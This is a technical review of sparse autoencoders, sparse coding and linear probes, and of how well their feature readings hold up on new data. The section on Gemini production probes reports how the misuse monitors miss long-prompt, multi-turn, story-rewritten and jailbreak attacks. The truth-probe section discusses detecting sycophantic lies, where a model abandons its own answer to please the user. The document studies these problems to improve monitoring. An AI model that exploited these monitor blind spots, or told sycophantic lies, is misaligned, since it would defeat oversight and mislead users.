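This example uses the triangle with features 1 and 2 fully on, η = 2/3 and λ = 0.01, and it leaves out the fourth step. The first round gives strengths of (0.33, 0.33, 0). Over later rounds, both active features rise to 0.54, then 0.69, and eventually 0.98, while the third stays at zero. The penalty keeps the active features 0.02 below their true strength of 1. The SAE encoder in the first section gave 0.5 for both features and could not correct those estimates.

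The first round of FISTA is a linear map followed by a bias and a ReLU, the same form as a standard SAE encoder. The later rounds do better because they work on the residual, which adjusts each feature's strength for what the other active features already account for. FISTA is slower, though, because it typically needs 100 to 300 rounds for every input.

Researchers call the fixed encoder "amortised" because it learns during training to estimate feature strengths, instead of solving for them on each input. The amortisation gap is the accuracy lost by using it. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that an encoder with one linear layer and a nonlinearity must have this gap if it has to handle every combination of two or more active features in superposition, even when sparse recovery is possible. They also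 measured the gap with 16 features in eight dimensions, three of them active, and supplied the true dictionary. An encoder with a hidden layer recovered the strengths nearly 10% better than the SAE encoder, and solving for each input did best.

A hidden layer doesn't necessarily help with new combinations, though. In the three-feature case, Barin Pacela and colleagues added a 256-unit hidden layer to the SAE encoder. The new encoder recovered the training pairs almost perfectly, but it decoded the withheld inputs as if they were made of training pairs. FISTA has no trained weights that could encode which features usually occur together.

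When the dictionary is unknown, sparse coding has to learn it. The usual method alternates between solving for the feature strengths with the current dictionary and adjusting the dictionary to reconstruct the activations better.

### Accuracy on new combinations

With the true dictionary, FISTA codes reached about 0.97 accuracy on the new combinations at every size from 50 to 10,000 features, so missing information doesn't explain why the other methods fail. With up to 500 features, learned dictionaries with per-input solving reached 0.92, compared with 0.83 for linear probes. SAE codes were not consistently more useful than the raw activations.

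At 10,000 features, dictionary learning fell behind the linear probes, and its mean correlation coefficient (MCC) dropped to about 0.3. MCC measures recovery by pairing each true feature with one learned feature and averaging the correlations between their strengths. Barin Pacela and colleagues take this result as a sign of how hard dictionary learning is at scale, but the amount of data is probably a large part of the cause. Each run had 5,000 training inputs, whatever the number of features. With ten features active at a time, each of 100 features occurs about 500 times, while each of 10,000 features occurs about five times. That is very little data for learning a direction in 139 dimensions, since each example also contains nine other features.

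With 100 features, the learned dictionary's MCC rose from about 0.5 with 100 inputs to 0.98 with 1,000. At 1,000 inputs, the accuracy on new combinations was 0.88, compared with 0.68 for the linear probe. More data, up to 100,000 inputs, hardly helped the SAEs. The ReLU version and the TopK version, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents, levelled off at an MCC of 0.35 to 0.45. The JumpReLU version, whose latents fire only above a learned threshold, fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

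### Dictionary or encoder

A poor SAE code could come from wrong directions in the dictionary or from an encoder that uses good directions badly. To find out which, Barin Pacela and colleagues kept each trained SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. For most SAEs this made little difference. The MCC was between about 0.15 and 0.4 with either method, while dictionaries learned by alternating between FISTA and dictionary updates reached 0.75 to 0.95. Starting FISTA from the SAE's own code also made no difference, as expected with a convex objective.

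Tuning FISTA's penalty λ over a wide range raised the MCC with 5,000 features from about 0.25 to 0.4 at best, still far below what the true dictionary allowed. The learned vectors had the right lengths, and correcting for length changed nothing, but they pointed in the wrong directions. With 5,000 features, their average cosine similarity to the true ones was only 0.2 to 0.35. Dictionaries learned with FISTA were no better at that size.

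The TopK SAE with 100 features was the exception. Its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true ones, and solving for each input with that dictionary gave an MCC of about 0.87 on the new combinations. Its encoder was much worse. Only about half of the latents it activated matched features that were on.

The exception also suggests that training was part of the problem for the other SAEs. With 100 features, the ReLU and JumpReLU versions activated roughly 90% of their latents on every input, even though only ten features were on. Their sparsity penalty was evidently too weak, and when an SAE isn't sparse, little in training pushes it toward the true directions. TopK enforces sparsity directly. But a stronger penalty may not be enough. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on 256 known features in 64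 dimensions, with five penalty strengths and over 260,000 training inputs. The SAEs reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly, but none recovered all 256 features. For a typical feature, the closest learned direction had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 with the true one.

Barin Pacela and colleagues have published two versions of their work, with nearly opposite conclusions about the main source of error. In the preprint, they describe the dictionary as the bottleneck. In the abstract of the August 2026 conference version, they write that the amortisation gap outweighs every other source of error, and that solving for each input helps substantially even with an SAE's dictionary. The preprint's main text calls the gains from replacing the encoder negligible, but its appendix reports consistent gains.

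A later experiment largely explains the disagreement. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, repeated the encoder swap with a million training inputs, 768 dimensions and about 60 active features. These are their results for ReLU SAEs:

| True features | Similarity of learned to true directions | MCC with the SAE's encoder | MCC with FISTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 |
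| 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.780 | 0.962 |
| 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.168 |

When an SAE's dictionary is good, the encoder causes most of the remaining error, and replacing it nearly solves the problem. But most of the SAE dictionaries in the preprint's runs were bad, and a better encoder can't make up for a bad dictionary.

Even then, the encoder may be the original cause. During training, an SAE updates its dictionary using the encoder's codes, so errors in the codes can make the learned directions wrong. Replacing the encoder after training doesn't correct those directions. Choi and colleagues tested this idea by using FISTA throughout training, with two additions: they refitted the feature strengths to remove the shrinkage caused by the penalty, and they discouraged features that fire together from having nearly the same direction. The method recovered the features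 almost perfectly at all four sizes in the table, even when some features were much rarer than others, so the breakdown at 10,000 features is not a fixed limit of dictionary learning. However, they did not withhold any combinations of features, so their result doesn't directly show that the recovered codes stay accurate under a compositional shift.

*The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders* also traces several SAE faults, including latents that never fire, to the shared encoder, and reports that they became less severe as reliance on the encoder decreased. Even a poor SAE dictionary can be a good starting point for further training. When Barin Pacela and colleagues continued training the TopK dictionary with FISTA, its MCC on new combinations with 100 features rose from 0.87 to 0.94 in five rounds. From a random start, it took about 50 rounds to reach the same level.

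### A shortcut or overlap

In the training data for these experiments, features from the second half of the list appear only when feature 1 is off, so a classifier can learn to treat them as evidence against feature 1. In the test data, they always appear with feature 1. A classifier could make this mistake even if every feature had its own dimension, so the failure might have little to do with superposition.

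The three-feature case shows how the two causes differ. Suppose the features have three perpendicular directions, and a linear probe computes z₁ + wz₃ and applies a threshold of 0.5. It classifies the training pairs perfectly for every w up to one half, including large negative values. The training data don't determine w, because features 1 and 3 never occur together. With w = 0 the probe also works on the withheld pair, but with w = −1 it scores the same 62.5% as before. When the features overlap in the plane, w = −1 is the only choice that is perfect in training, so any probe of this form that fits the training data perfectly must fail on the withheld pair.

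The larger experiment includes a control for the shortcut. The classifier that used FISTA's codes from the true dictionary was trained on the same inputs, with the same misleading clue, and still scored about 0.97. With 5,000 training inputs, then, the shortcut lowers the score by at most about three points when the codes separate the features properly. The loss can be larger. In the experiment that varied the amount of data, the learned and true dictionaries both gave 0.88, so some of the errors must have come from the classifier itself.

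We can also estimate how much accuracy a linear probe should lose from the overlap alone. For 100 features in 47 dimensions, the bound from the previous section implies that the average squared inner product between a probe and another feature's direction is at least about 0.011. Nine other active features then typically shift the probe's reading by about 0.18. If those shifts are roughly normal, a threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer on about 85% of inputs with feature 1 on. The estimate for 500 features is almost the same.

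This calculation assumes that no combinations are new, yet its estimate is close to the linear probes' score of 0.83. At these sizes, overlap therefore seems to explain nearly all of their shortfall. Even without new pairings, the test would be harder for a linear probe than the training data, because feature 1 is always on in the test. Inputs with feature 1 off are much easier, since interference would have to reach nearly three times its typical size to cause an error. The 0.68 from the other experiment is well below the estimate, so the withheld pairs or the limited data probably lowered the score further.

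The two causes also reinforce each other. When interference makes the classifier's reading of feature 1 noisy, the misleading clue improves training accuracy, so the classifier relies on it more. If the reading were accurate, the clue would add almost nothing. One could separate the effects completely by training the linear probe twice, once on the same overlapping activations with no pairs withheld, and once with the same pairs withheld but a separate dimension for each feature.

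### Two language models

Barin Pacela and colleagues also tried sparse coding on two real language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They followed the protocol of SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, in which a classifier sorts texts using a model's activations or the codes derived from them. They used eight datasets for Pythia, each with 4,000 training and 1,000 test texts.

Sparse coding beat classifiers trained on the raw activations by only about 0.2 percentage points, which on the Pythia datasets is about 16 of 8,000 test texts. The comparison with SAEs is also weak, because the Pythia SAEs were trained on 50,000 tokens, whereas Choi and colleagues used 500 million for models of similar size.

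More importantly, the training and test texts came from the same distribution, and no combinations of features were withheld from training. The results are therefore no evidence that real models suffer from the compositional failure, or that sparse coding would prevent it. The small margin isn't evidence against the synthetic results either, since linear probes often do well on familiar combinations in those experiments too.

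Testing for this failure in a real model would require texts that pair two concepts never paired in the probe's training data. A drop in accuracy on such texts could have yet another cause, because the activation for a new combination may not be the sum of the two concepts' separate contributions. *Beyond Decodability* reports that vision models trained from scratch often lack this additive structure, even when a linear classifier can detect their features. The structure appeared only when the training data were very diverse. Without it, even a perfect dictionary and solver could identify the wrong features in a new combination.

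## How probes hold up on new data in real language models

The synthetic experiments changed only which features occurred together. In a real language model, new texts usually differ from a probe's training texts in several ways at once, such as language, length and topic. If the probe then fails, there are at least four candidate causes:

- Features that were rare in the training texts are common in the new ones and interfere with the reading.
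- The probe learned a concept that merely accompanied its target, and the two no longer occur together.
- The target's own direction changes with the context.
- The readings still rank the texts correctly, but they have all shifted, so the old threshold is in the wrong place.

Many studies score probes by AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a random text with the concept gets a higher reading than a random text without it. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a score below 0.5 means texts without the concept tend to get higher readings than texts with it. Adding the same amount to every reading doesn't change the AUC, so a misplaced threshold can't explain a low AUC.

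### Alignment between contexts

Suppose a probe learns to tell squares from circles using only red shapes, and someone then tests it on blue ones. Let v_red be the average activation for red squares minus the average for red circles, and let v_blue be the same difference for blue shapes. As Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, show, a probe that points along v_red has an error rate on blue shapes of approximately

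Φ(−(‖v_blue‖ / 2σ) · cos(v_red, v_blue))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and σ is the standard deviation of the probe's readings within each class of blue shapes. The formula assumes roughly normal readings and a threshold midway between the two blue classes, so it excludes errors caused by a misplaced threshold.

If ‖v_blue‖/2σ is 2, a probe trained on blue shapes would make about 2% errors. These are the error rates for the probe trained on red shapes:

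| Cosine between the two directions | Error on blue shapes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 16% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −0.5 | 84% |
| −1 | 98% |

At a cosine of 0, the probe does no better than chance, even though blue squares and circles are as easy to separate as before. At −1, it is almost always wrong, so reversing its predictions would make it accurate.

Yang and colleagues tested the link between alignment and transfer in Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model. They used 18 bilingual concepts, such as English–Spanish, each with 80 word pairs. Removing the nonlinearity from the preceding MLP layer improved alignment for all 18 concepts. Probe accuracy in new contexts improved or held steady for 17, but the average gain was only about one percentage point.

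The cosine can fall even if the concept's direction stays the same. In the linear model, the difference between two class averages includes every feature that is more active in one class than in the other. Suppose the concept has direction (1, 0) and another feature has direction (0, 1). If the other feature appears only with the concept in the training texts and only without it in the new texts, the two differences are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. If the other feature is twice as strong, they are (1, 2) and (1, −2), and the cosine is −0.6. Superposition doesn't cause this failure, since the two features are perpendicular.

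We therefore can't tell from a low cosine whether the concept's direction changed or the probe learned an accompanying concept. Interference from features unrelated to the label mainly increases σ instead.

### Sparse autoencoder latents on altered datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of probe on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, mainly using Gemma-2-9B. The baseline was a logistic regression on the raw activation at the last token. The other was a logistic regression on the latents that a released SAE computed from the same activation, using only those whose average activity differed most between the two classes (usually 16 or 128 of them).

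They expected latents to help most when the training data were scarce or misleading. A raw activation in Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 entries, and they trained probes on at most 1,024 texts, so many directions fit the training labels. Some of those directions track accidental cues. A probe limited to a few latents, each standing for one concept, should be less likely to fit such cues.

Kantamneni and colleagues used validation scores to pick the best probing method for each dataset. With ample, balanced data, adding probes trained on sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents to the five ordinary methods slightly lowered the average test AUC, although the SAE probes were picked for 14 datasets. SAE probes also didn't help on average when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong.

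Eight of the datasets had test texts that differed in kind from the training texts. Three test sets were in another language, three had altered names or cartoon characters in place of historical figures, and two were harder tests of grammar and logic. On these sets, the SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on raw activations. This was the most surprising result, because clean concepts should carry over to new texts better than accidental cues.

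To test whether accidental cues caused the drop in AUC, Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, then removed the less relevant ones. On two of the tasks, this raised the AUC on the altered texts by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the probes had lost.

One of those tasks was to detect the phrase "living room", and one latent seemed ideal for it. Its AUC was 0.99 on English texts but only 0.64 on French ones. The latent didn't fire on the French phrase at all, so it seems to represent the English words rather than the room. Alternatively, the French phrase may raise the latent's pre-activation, but not past its threshold. The latent would then output zero, so the AUC wouldn't show the increase. Comparing the pre-activations would settle the question.

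In another dataset, where the task was to tell AI-generated text from human text, the cause was clearly an accompanying cue. The AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop. One latent reached an AUC of 0.82 although it fired mostly on punctuation, and the logistic regression on raw activations also responded most strongly to punctuation.

A reader of *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a summary that Kantamneni and Engels posted online, objected to using one layer for every task. A concept might need only a few latents at some other layer, and a poor choice of layer would hurt a probe limited to a few latents more than one that uses the whole activation. This could explain some of the deficit on ordinary data, but not why the living-room latent, which was nearly perfect at the chosen layer, got worse when the language changed.

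Other evidence on how well latents work on new kinds of data is mixed. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in new kinds of prompt. They said their team was giving SAE research a lower priority, partly for this reason. But in image models, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that SAE features classified unfamiliar kinds of images better than the original embeddings did.

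"Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines" (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) responds to a different negative result. *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, had found that SAEs did worse than simpler methods both at steering a model's output and at detecting concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen address the steering half. They chose and labelled latents by matching their activity to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, and they set the steering strength separately for each latent. SAEs then steered nearly as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, but not as well as prompting.

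The reply suggests that poor choice and labelling of latents caused much of the steering deficit. It doesn't change the covariate-shift result, because Jørgensen and Hansen didn't test probes on altered texts, and Kantamneni and colleagues had already used labelled data to choose the latents for their SAE probes.

### Long prompts and many turns in Gemini

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained several probe designs on short prompts and synthetic multi-turn conversations. They tested the probes on new examples of both, on jailbreaks, and on attacks hidden in prompts of close to a million tokens.

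The simplest design applies a linear probe to every token and averages the readings. An attention probe first passes each activation through a small neural network, then takes a weighted average with learned weights. The researchers selected a design that computes these weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. They also took the highest running average of an ordinary linear probe's readings.

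| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Linear, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Attention, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |

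The probes in the two linear rows were trained the same way and differ only in how they combine the token readings, so the nearly total failure on long prompts doesn't show that the concept's direction changed or that the information was missing. Averaging is enough to cause it. If 1,000 tokens of an attack each give a reading of 5 and 899,000 tokens of ordinary code each give −1, the average is −0.99, almost the same as the −1 for code alone.

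Taking the highest reading avoids this dilution, but the highest reading tends to rise with prompt length. The highest of 1,000 independent normal readings is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of a million is about 4.9. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so these figures are only a guide, but a threshold chosen on short prompts will tend to be too low for long ones. The running-average probe also raised false alarms on 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Averaging over short windows before taking the maximum reduces the noise, which probably helps explain why the selected design kept both kinds of error low.

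Training an attention probe on long prompts worked slightly better on long attacks, but it cost 22 times as much. The selected design was trained without any long prompts.

The multi-turn failures are harder to explain, because the training data included multi-turn attacks and the selected design still missed a quarter of them. It also missed 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story, compared with 48% for the simple linear average. But for standard jailbreaks, the misses fell from 70% to 2.4%. These results use a fixed threshold, and Kramár and colleagues didn't test whether the remaining failures came from the threshold, a change of direction or interference. They concluded that wide generalisation needs both a better design and diverse training data.

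### Uncertainty probes

Some probes try to predict from a model's activations whether its answer is correct. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 of these, always with 1,800 examples, and moved the training data progressively further from the test data. They measured how well each probe ranked answers by reliability, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. These are the scores of the probe that held up best in Llama-3.1-8B, a small neural network that reads a middle layer:

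| Training data | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Several other datasets, some with the same task | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |

For short answers, using the probability that the model gave to its own answer scored 0.57 with no training. Almost every probe scored lower when its training data came from elsewhere.

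The activations still contained information about correctness, since linear probes did well when trained and tested on the same dataset. Stacey and colleagues concluded that the relationship between activations and correctness had changed. A misplaced threshold can't explain the drop either, because the score depends only on how the probe ranks examples. But the result doesn't show whether the direction for correctness changed or the original probe relied on a cue that accompanied correctness in its training data, since a new probe could learn a new cue for each dataset.

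One of the datasets, PubMedQA, contains questions about medical research. The model sometimes answered only "yes" or "no", and AlignScore, the automatic measure of correctness, gave those answers low scores. A probe could therefore partly succeed by detecting the form of the answer, which wouldn't help on a dataset where every answer is short.

A probe's score also depends on how correctness is defined. When a language model supplied the training labels for PubMedQA instead, the probe scored 0.69 against that model's labels but −0.08 against AlignScore's, on the same kind of question. Part of the apparent change in the model's representation may therefore be a change in what the labels measure.

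Choices that made little difference on familiar data, such as which layer to probe, mattered more on unfamiliar data. When the training data came from a different task, probes on middle-layer activations scored 0.25 on average, compared with −0.05 for the last layer. Linear probes fitted to the same data scored 0.26 with gradient descent and 0.05 with exact least squares, although the exact fit was also worse on familiar data. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their shifts mix changes in topic, answer length and difficulty, so they can't attribute the loss to any one of these.

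### Probes for truth and lying

How well a truth probe works on new data depends heavily on which kinds of falsehood the training and test data contain. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B using five kinds of true and false statements: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds. However, the probes did little better than chance (an AUC of about 0.55) at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user.

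Probes also failed on a dataset in which the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest. The user expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues count true statements as lies. A probe trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, well below chance. Because the labels are reversed, a probe that had learned only factual truth would have scored close to 0. The score of 0.28 suggests that the probe combined factual truth with something else, perhaps whether the statement fitted the user's expectation.

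One might hope to predict such failures from the cosine between two probes. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), most pairs of truth probes had cosines below 0.5, and only aligned probes transferred. But the ordinary cosine is an unreliable guide, because it counts every dimension equally, including the thousands along which the activations hardly vary. Ying and colleagues found that it accounted for 56% of the variance in AUC between datasets. A cosine weighted by the covariance Σ of the test activations accounted for 98%:

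cos_Σ(w, w′) = wᵀΣw′ / √((wᵀΣw)(w′ᵀΣw′))

A follow-up paper, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026), explains why the AUC and the weighted cosine are so closely related. Let s be the difference between a probe's average readings for the two classes, divided by the standard deviation within a class. With balanced classes and normally distributed readings, the AUC is Φ(s/√2). If the best probe for the new data separates the classes very well, the weighted cosine with that probe is about s/√(4 + s²). For s = 1, the AUC is 0.76 and the cosine is 0.45. For s = 2, they are 0.92 and 0.71. Plotting the AUC against the cosine gives close to a straight line over most of the range. The AUC of 0.55 for sycophantic lies corresponds to a cosine of about 0.09, and the AUC of 0.28 to about −0.38.

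The relationship held across three models and 24 datasets. The weighted cosine explained at least 93% of the variance, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6%. The relationship weakens when the classes are unbalanced or hard to separate, or when the comparison probe is a simple difference of averages. Computing the weighted cosine also requires labelled examples of the new data, so it can't be used to predict failures on unlabelled data. Since s is signal divided by noise, a low weighted cosine could come from a weaker signal or from more interference.

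Training on all the kinds of data together restored good performance, including on sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has a general truth direction that training on a single kind of data misses. But joint training could also succeed without any shared direction. If two domains have perpendicular truth directions of equal length, a probe along their sum has a cosine of 0.71 with each, and by the earlier formula its error would be only about 8% in both. It would be more convincing to train a probe on all the domains but one and test it on the one left out.

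There is better evidence that context can change what a truth probe reads. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that telling the model to judge whether statements were correct changed the probes' directions and noticeably improved transfer from arithmetic to factual statements. The tasks were the same with and without the instruction, so a change of topic can't explain the improvement. The instruction could still have activated another feature that correlates with truth, such as preparation to answer "correct". Further training can also change the directions. Ying and colleagues found that probes transferred better between ordinary falsehoods and sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama-3.3-70B than in the chat version, with an AUC of 0.74 instead of 0.62.

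A probe may transfer perfectly to new topics without detecting deception itself. In *Rift* (2026), probes on a small Qwen model separated lies from honest answers with an AUC of 1.000 when trained on one of geography, science and history and tested on another. The format stayed the same across topics, and *Rift* notes that the probe may have learned the surface structure of the lies. Ruling this out would require a test on lies in a different format.

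### How much overlap could explain

None of these studies of real models varied how much features overlap. Barin Pacela and colleagues examined overlap and probe failure together, but on synthetic data. We can still estimate how much damage interference would do from the earlier example with 16,384 features, where probes perpendicular to the 100 common features kept the standard deviation of the interference down to 0.16.

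Suppose a different 100 features are common in the new texts. The probes are not protected against these features, so the standard deviation rises to about 0.23. With the old threshold of 0.65, false firings per input rise from about 0.4 to about 32, even though no feature's direction has changed. But the AUC of a typical probe stays above 0.999.

The interference would have to be about 25 times larger still to lower the AUC to 0.55, the value for sycophantic lies. Random overlap is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the failures that show up in AUC. Overlap with features that correlate with the label could lower the AUC much more, but it is hard to distinguish from the probe learning a concept that accompanies the label. Counting false positives at a fixed threshold would reveal more about ordinary interference in a real model than comparing AUCs.

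## Tests of sparse autoencoders on features known in advance

Researchers can count false firings only if they know which features were really on, and they can know that only with synthetic activations. An early test with synthetic activations helped persuade researchers that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were worth using on language models. SAEs have done much worse in later tests with more complicated data.

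### The 2022 experiment

In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) generated activations from 512 random feature directions in 256 dimensions. About five features were active at a time, with strengths between 0 and 1. Some features were active more often than others, and some tended to be active together. The SAE was the standard kind described in the first section.

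The researchers scored an SAE by finding the learned direction with the highest cosine similarity to each true feature, then averaging these similarities. With suitable settings, the SAE found nearly all the true directions. The researchers had thought it might reconstruct the activations well without finding them.

They varied two settings:

- **The sparsity penalty.** Recovery was good over about a tenfold range, from 0.03 to 0.3. With a weaker penalty, the SAE still reconstructed its inputs well but recovered the features poorly.
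- **The size of the dictionary.** Recovery was nearly complete when the dictionary had between one and eight times as many latents as there were true features, though larger dictionaries needed a stronger penalty. The score is lenient here, because it ignores duplicate latents and latents that match nothing.

The true features of a language model are unknown, so one can't choose these settings by comparing the result with them. Sharkey and colleagues therefore looked for other signs of the right dictionary size. The first was dead latents, which never fire and which appeared on the synthetic data when the dictionary was too large or the penalty too strong. The second was a range of penalties over which both parts of the loss stayed nearly constant. The third was agreement between SAEs of different sizes, since two dictionaries must resemble each other if both have found the true features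 but need not if both are wrong.

Sharkey and colleagues found the signs hard to interpret in a transformer with 31 million parameters. No latents died even in the largest dictionaries, and SAEs of different sizes often learned quite different features. The researchers tentatively suggested that the model might store over 100,000 features in 256 dimensions. Sharkey later regretted publishing that figure and came to suspect that the SAEs had not trained for long enough. The group also listed as a possible explanation that the synthetic data had too little superposition, with only twice as many features as dimensions.

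In 2023, two teams, one supervised by Sharkey and one at Anthropic, used SAEs to find interpretable latents in language models. But SAEs weren't guaranteed to work even on small synthetic problems. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reports that SAEs trained on such models learned directions for combinations of features, whatever the learning rate or penalty. This largely persisted even when 75% of the SAE's inputs each contained a single true feature.

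### How SynthSAEBench generates an activation

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench because earlier synthetic tests were small and each used its own data. Their generator makes an activation in four steps:

1. **Firing.** The generator draws a normally distributed number for each feature, and the feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold. A feature meant to fire on 40% of inputs has a threshold of 0.25, and one meant to fire on 0.05% has a threshold of 3.29. The draws are weakly correlated, so some features tend to fire together.
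2. **Strength.** Each firing feature gets a strength from a normal distribution, with negative values replaced by zero. The average strength is 5 for the most common feature and 4 for the rarest.
3. **Hierarchy.** Some features are children of others, as "golden retriever" is of "dog". A child can fire only if its parent does, at most one child of each parent can fire, and a child's strength scales with its parent's. These rules would make children too rare, so the generator raises their initial probabilities. A child meant to fire on 2% of inputs, with a parent that fires on 10%, starts at 20% plus a correction for competition with its siblings.
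4. **Sum.** The generator multiplies each feature's direction by its strength, adds up the results and adds a constant vector.

As in the earlier idealised calculation, the standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active on each input. Of the features, 10,880 belong to 128 four-level trees, and the other 5,504 have no parents or children. The average cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour is about 0.15.

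Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million of these activations and compared them mainly on three measures:

- **Explained variance** is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs.
- **Mean correlation coefficient (MCC)** again pairs latents with true features one to one, but here it averages the cosine similarities of their directions instead of the correlations between their strengths. Random latents would score about 0.15.
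- **F1** treats each latent as a detector for the true feature closest to its direction. Precision is the share of the latent's firings in which the feature was on, and recall is the share of the feature's firings that the latent caught. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), averaged over latents. Any output above zero counts as firing.

### Five kinds of SAE

The standard SAE's penalty makes latents too weak. A reader of the 2022 post showed this with an example in which an SAE with one latent has to reproduce the number 2, and its loss is the squared error plus the size of its output x. The loss (x − 2)² + x is lowest at x = 1.5, so the output that minimizes the loss is a quarter too small.

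Newer designs avoid this shrinkage by limiting how many latents fire instead of how strongly they fire. TopK applies the limit to each input, while BatchTopK applies it to a whole batch, so complicated inputs can use more latents than simple ones. JumpReLU leaves values above its learned thresholds unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, an input of 0.9 stays at 0.9, while an ordinary ReLU with a bias of −0.5 would reduce it to 0.4.

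A Matryoshka SAE consists of several nested SAEs. In the benchmark, the first 128 latents must reconstruct the activation by themselves, and so must the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 4,096. Training minimises the sum of the four errors, which encourages the SAE to put common, general features in the earliest latents. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose their latents one at a time, as described below.

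Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report these results for SAEs with 25 active latents per input (an L0 of 25). The last column shows F1 with 20 active latents.

| SAE | Explained variance | MCC | F1 | F1 at L0 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.765 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| BatchTopK | 0.792 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| JumpReLU | 0.795 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Matryoshka | 0.779 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
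| Matching Pursuit | 0.835 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best but were second worst at reconstructing the activations, ahead of only the standard SAE. Matching Pursuit reconstructed the activations best, so anyone choosing among these SAEs by explained variance would pick it, but its latents were by far the least accurate, as measured by F1.

The choice of L0 also matters a lot. Lowering it from 25 to 20 raised F1 by 0.09 for BatchTopK and JumpReLU, even though about 25 of the 4,096 most common features are on in a typical input. This narrowed their gap to the best Matryoshka SAE from 0.15 to about 0.06. The benchmark paper attributes the result to absorption, a fault covered in the next section.

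Recall rose with L0 and precision fell. Much of this follows from simple counting. If 25 tracked features are on and 45 latents fire, at least 20 of the firings are false, so overall precision can't exceed 56%. If only 15 latents fire, overall recall can't exceed 60%. MCC is much less sensitive to L0 because it doesn't depend on when latents fire. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on the same data, five types at each of seven L0 values from 15 to 45. As L0 increased, MCC levelled off or rose gently, while F1 mostly fell. An SAE's latents can therefore have fairly good directions and still fire at the wrong times.

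Matryoshka's lead may depend on the hierarchy in the data. The benchmark's trees have 128 features at the top level, 512 at the next and 2,048 at the third, the same numbers as the SAE's first three groups of latents. This match can't fully explain the lead, because Matryoshka SAEs also led on a version with deeper trees and two children per parent, although that version still had 128 trees. On the synthetic data of Choi and colleagues, which has no hierarchy, Matryoshka SAEs recovered features worse than BatchTopK SAEs. Shi and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs also didn't stand out on models of board games, where the board position supplies the ground truth.

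### Comparison with labelled probes

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained a logistic probe for each of the 4,096 most common features, using two million correctly labeled activations. The probes had a mean precision of 0.980, a mean recall of 0.968 and a mean F1 of 0.974. The SAEs' lower F1 is therefore not due to information missing from the activations.

The comparison favours the probes in two ways. They were trained with labels, while SAEs are trained without them. Their thresholds were also tuned separately for each feature to maximise F1, while an SAE latent counted as firing whenever its output was above zero. Some of the gap between 0.88 and 0.974 could therefore come from the SAEs' untuned thresholds. Nobody has reported the SAEs' scores with tuned thresholds.

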